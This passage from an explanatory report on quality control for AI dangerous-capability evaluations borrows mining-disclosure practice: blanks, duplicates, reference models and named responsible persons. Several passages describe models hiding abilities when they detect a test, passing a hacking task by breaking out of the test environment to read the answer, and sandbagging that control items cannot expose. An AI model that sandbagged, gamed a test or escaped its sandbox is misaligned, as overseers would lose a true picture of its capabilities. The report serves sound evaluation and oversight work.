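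For example, suppose the middle reference model usually solves 60 of its 100 tasks, with limits of about 53 and 67, and this time it solves 50. Nine of the ten extra failures are among 12 tasks that use the same software environment. The evaluator repeats those 12 tasks and 12 others. If the model solves the usual number, the fault was probably temporary, and the evaluator should repeat everything that ran during the same hours. If the 12 tasks fail again, the environment is probably broken. The evaluator then repairs it and repeats all the tasks that use it, say 48 of the 400, for every model. The results of the other 352 tasks can stand.

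The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators who find a problem to document it, consider re-running the affected parts, and record what they did about it.

Repeats also give an evaluator a second chance to get the result they prefer. The plan should therefore specify that the new marks replace the old ones whether they are higher or lower, and the evaluator should publish both sets. The table gives a possible rule for each kind of failure.

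| Failure | First step | What to reject if the failure is real |
|---|---|---|
| The model's version or hash is wrong | Find out which runs used the wrong model | All of those runs |
| Duplicates disagree more than expected | Grade both sets of transcripts again | Nothing, if the model is just erratic; otherwise the marks or runs affected by the fault |
| A reference model is outside its limits | Repeat the failed tasks and their neighbours | Every result that shares the cause |
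| The grader passes too many planted wrong answers | Have a second grader mark all transcripts | The marks, but not the transcripts |
| The model passes a blank | Read the transcript and look for an honest solution | Passes obtained with the same trick; repeat those tasks after closing the loophole |
| The second evaluator's score is too far from the first | Compare settings and transcripts | The score, until someone finds the cause |

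An evaluator doesn't always have to repeat a faulty test. A token budget that is too low can normally only lower a score, so if the model still reaches 66%, the developer has enough reason to add safeguards. Contamination normally raises a score, so a model that scores 45% despite seeing some of the tasks beforehand is still below the threshold. This reasoning fails if a second fault moves the score in the opposite direction.

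### When a failure should raise the risk estimate

When a test fails because a server breaks down or the grader has a bug, the test is void and the evaluator has learned nothing about the model. If the evaluator thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance the model was above the threshold, the estimate should still be 30% afterwards. It would be a mistake to lower it because the void test found no dangerous ability.

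Other failures are evidence about the model itself. Suppose a model's score drops sharply when the prompt mentions a dangerous-capability test, and that this happens with 30% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below it. The drop triples the odds that the model is above the threshold, raising the probability from 30% to about 56%. Both rates for the drop are invented, since nobody has measured them, and an assessor would have to estimate them. But the probability should rise if hiding an ability is more common among models that have it.

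Cheating can lower a model's score but raise its assessed risk. If a model passes a hacking task by breaking out of its test environment and reading the answer, the pass is invalid and the score should go down. But breaking out is itself a hacking skill, which a model doesn't show by remembering a published solution. The evaluator should therefore report the escape separately and count it towards the risk.

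Evidence that people tampered with a test should also raise the estimate. If someone at the developer changed the marks or supplied a special version of the model, the developer's other scores deserve less trust too. An honest labelling mistake might look the same at first, so the evaluator should check the custody log before concluding that anyone tampered.

Srivastava's framework doesn't allow full deployment while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It allows restricted use only with a safeguard outside the model that has been shown to stop the harm from reaching people. Releasing the model to only 1% of users wouldn't be enough, since that limits only the scale of the harm.

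### What the checks cost

No published cost for a full evaluation of this kind is known, and the international network's guidance discusses cost without giving figures. The number of runs still allows a rough estimate of the added cost. The mining-rate plan adds 80 runs to the basic 400, an increase of 20%, while the larger plan adds 859 and roughly triples the total.

The July 2025 joint testing exercise allowed agents up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so 859 extra runs could use up to 2.1 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million, that many tokens would cost about $4,300. The same number of runs on questions that took 5,000 tokens each would cost about $9.

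Staff time depends less on the kind of test. The estimates below assume half an hour to write and check each blank and ten minutes to read each transcript.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing the plan and keeping the custody log | 8 |
| Preparing and disguising the reference models | 8 |
| Writing 59 blanks | 30 |
| Reading the transcripts of the blanks | 10 |
| Setting up the second evaluator's runs | 16 |
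| Reading 40 transcripts on which two graders disagree | 7 |
| Total | 79 |

At $60 an hour, this is about $4,700. For a test of short questions, staff time is almost the entire cost of the checks. For long agent tasks, the runs can cost about as much as the staff. The estimate leaves out the repeated runs needed to establish the reference models' usual scores, but the evaluator can reuse those scores in later evaluations, along with the blanks if they stay secret.

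The international network says it remains an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. The custody log, the plan and a recalculation of the score from the logs should come first, since they need no extra runs. Having a second grader mark the stored transcripts also takes few resources. If the evaluator can do only 80 extra runs, 29 blanks and 51 reference runs might be a better split than the one used in mining. The blanks would have a 95% chance of revealing cheating that affects 10% of items. One reference model with known results on the 51 tasks would reveal large faults, with limits of about 9 points either side.

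This split omits duplicates because the margin of error used for the threshold already includes the noise between runs. The evaluator needs duplicates to compare two runs or two models. The split also omits the second evaluator's runs, which are expensive to set up and uninformative in small numbers. With 16 shared tasks, two honest evaluators could easily differ by 15 points.

None of these control items would expose a model that sandbags consistently. When testing for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator who can train the model should probably do so before paying for more duplicates or a second evaluator.

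### What Canadian mining companies must disclose

The Toronto Stock Exchange and the Ontario Securities Commission set up a task force in 1997, after the Bre-X fraud. Its final report, *Setting New Standards* (1999), recommended that a "Qualified Person" approve all exploration information released by listed companies and be responsible for its accuracy, according to The Northern Miner's *Ontario, Quebec committees urge tighter disclosure standards*. The interim version described this person as a licensed engineer or geoscientist with at least five years' experience, whose professional body can discipline its members, according to The Northern Miner's *Key recommendations of the task force*.

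According to Simón Méndez, *Setting New Standards* also recommended that each batch of 20 samples include a duplicate, a coarse blank and a reference sample, and that some of the powder go to another laboratory. At that rate, a 400-item evaluation would include 20 duplicates, 20 blanks and 20 reference items.

Canadian regulators then turned much of the report into a binding rule, National Instrument 43-101. The Ontario Securities Commission (2000) described the new rule as consistent with the task force's recommendations. But its quality control requirements concern what companies must describe. The current text, the British Columbia Securities Commission's *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2011), requires a company that publishes technical information about an important property to name the qualified person and state that person's relationship to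 the company. The company must also say whether a qualified person has verified the data, describe how, and explain any failure to verify it. When it publishes exploration results, it must summarise its quality control measures. The full technical report must include the results of those measures and the author's opinion on whether they were adequate.

None of these provisions specifies how many blanks, duplicates or reference samples to use. A company could apparently comply by accurately describing a weak programme, although the qualified person would have to sign an opinion on it. Industry guidance is more specific. *Quality control reporting requirements by the mining industry*, from the magazine of CIM, the Canadian mining institute, quotes a passage that names duplicates, blanks and standards.

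Companies have followed the rule unevenly. Simón Méndez looked at 16 technical reports found through a web search in 2006, and half of them gave no relevant details of quality control. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice 43-311 Review of Mineral Resource Estimates in Technical Reports* (2020) covers 86 reports that regulators examined by late 2018. The regulators generally found good descriptions of quality control, and in more than half of the reports these went beyond adequate. The two reviews used different samples and standards, so we can't tell from them how much practice improved.

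The reports were weaker on the qualified person's own checking of the data. More than 20% of the 86 reports described it incompletely, as did almost 30% of those where earlier owners had collected much of the data. The regulators reminded qualified persons that a company's quality control is different from their own independent verification. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by describing a developer's checks as their own.

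The review also required ten companies to amend and refile their reports. Six only had to explain more, but four had to revise their estimates of how much metal was in the ground, and one of those withdrew its estimate. Regulators got these changes by reading the reports, without taking any samples, which is an argument for requiring detailed disclosure even when nobody plans to repeat the tests.

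The regulators also used blind duplicates to check their own reviews. A referee picked three of the reports at random, and staff who hadn't seen them before carried out nine repeat reviews. The referee kept the results confidential until the last review was finished. The scores were highly repeatable, though three reports are a small sample. The same method would work for checking people who grade AI transcripts.

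In June 2025 the Canadian Securities Administrators proposed replacing the rule (*Proposed Repeal and Replacement of National Instrument 43-101*, 2025). The existing version still seems to be in force. In May 2026 they proposed small changes to it (*Proposed Amendments to National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects*, 2026), and their news release of 3 December 2026 still cites it under its present title.

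### What AI developers and evaluators must disclose

The closest AI equivalents are newer and mostly voluntary.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it says about quality control | Control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Setting New Standards* | Recommendations from 1999 | Named qualified person, quality control programme | Recommended: three per batch of 20, plus re-assays |
| NI 43-101 | Binding in Canada, replacement proposed | Named qualified person, summary of quality control, data verification | No required number |
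| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but signing is a way to show compliance with a binding law | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | No known requirement |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, no final version known | Practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | No requirement |
| International network's guidance | Voluntary, finished in July 2026 | Logs, versions, repeat runs, checks on graders | No blanks or blind reference models |

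The EU code comes closest to a legal requirement. According to the international network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity generally means that a score reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than a fault in the test. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test, and reproducibility means that someone else can obtain it again. Reference models and blanks would be good evidence of internal validity, and re-runs would be good evidence of reproducibility, but a developer could try to demonstrate both in other ways.

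The American guidelines are at an earlier stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidelines are meant to be voluntary, so even a final version would not require anyone to use control items.

The international network's guidance includes rough equivalents of duplicates, planted answers and reference samples, but it doesn't ask for blanks.

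AI companies also rarely name anyone who resembles a qualified person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 0% for having an executive dedicated to risk, a role that only Anthropic described in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores are based on written policies, and a company may do more in practice or have changed its policy since.

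The same policies are gaining legal weight. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies that sign the EU code must send their policies to the EU's AI Office, and a California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a policy promised a certain number of blanks or a second evaluator, that promise might become enforceable, which could also discourage companies from making specific promises.

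### An example of a published result

An AI evaluator could adapt the Canadian approach by naming a responsible person, describing the checks and explaining what nobody verified. It could go further by giving the number and results of the control items. For the 400 hacking tasks, the published summary might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | 208 of 400 tasks solved (52%); upper end of the margin 56.1%, threshold 60% |
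| Duplicates | All 400 tasks run twice; the results differed on 41 |
| Reference models | Three models on 100 tasks each; one was outside its limits because of a broken environment |
| Repeats | 48 tasks run again for every model after the repair; the new model's score rose from 50.5% to 52% |
| Blanks | 59, none passed; cheating on 5% or more of such items is unlikely |
| Second evaluator | 100 tasks; score 2 points lower, within the agreed limit |
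| Not verified | Sandbagging, because the evaluator could not train the model |
| Responsible person | Name, qualifications and relationship to the developer |

The entry on repeats matters because a reader who saw only the final 52% would not know that a check had failed. Given the entry on sandbagging, a regulator should treat the 52% as the model's performance in the test, which could be lower than what it can do.

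The evaluator should keep the blanks and the identity of the reference models secret, or developers and future models could learn to recognise them. Publishing the counts and results reveals much less. CAISI recommends sharing transcripts, or at least the settings and how staff reviewed the transcripts, so that others can look for cheating. It suggests that evaluation developers could release solutions only on request to keep them out of training data. For hacking tasks, the evaluator may have to restrict access to the transcripts too.

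A published result should also have an expiry date, because the model or its tools may change. Srivastava suggests matching the response to the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on the changed part. If the evidence depends critically on that part, a small patch requires a review, a minor change requires a new test, and a major change invalidates the old evidence. So a slight retraining of the hacking model would require another test, but a new colour scheme for its website would require no action. Many small patches can add up to a large change, so the evaluator should also limit how many can pass without a new test.
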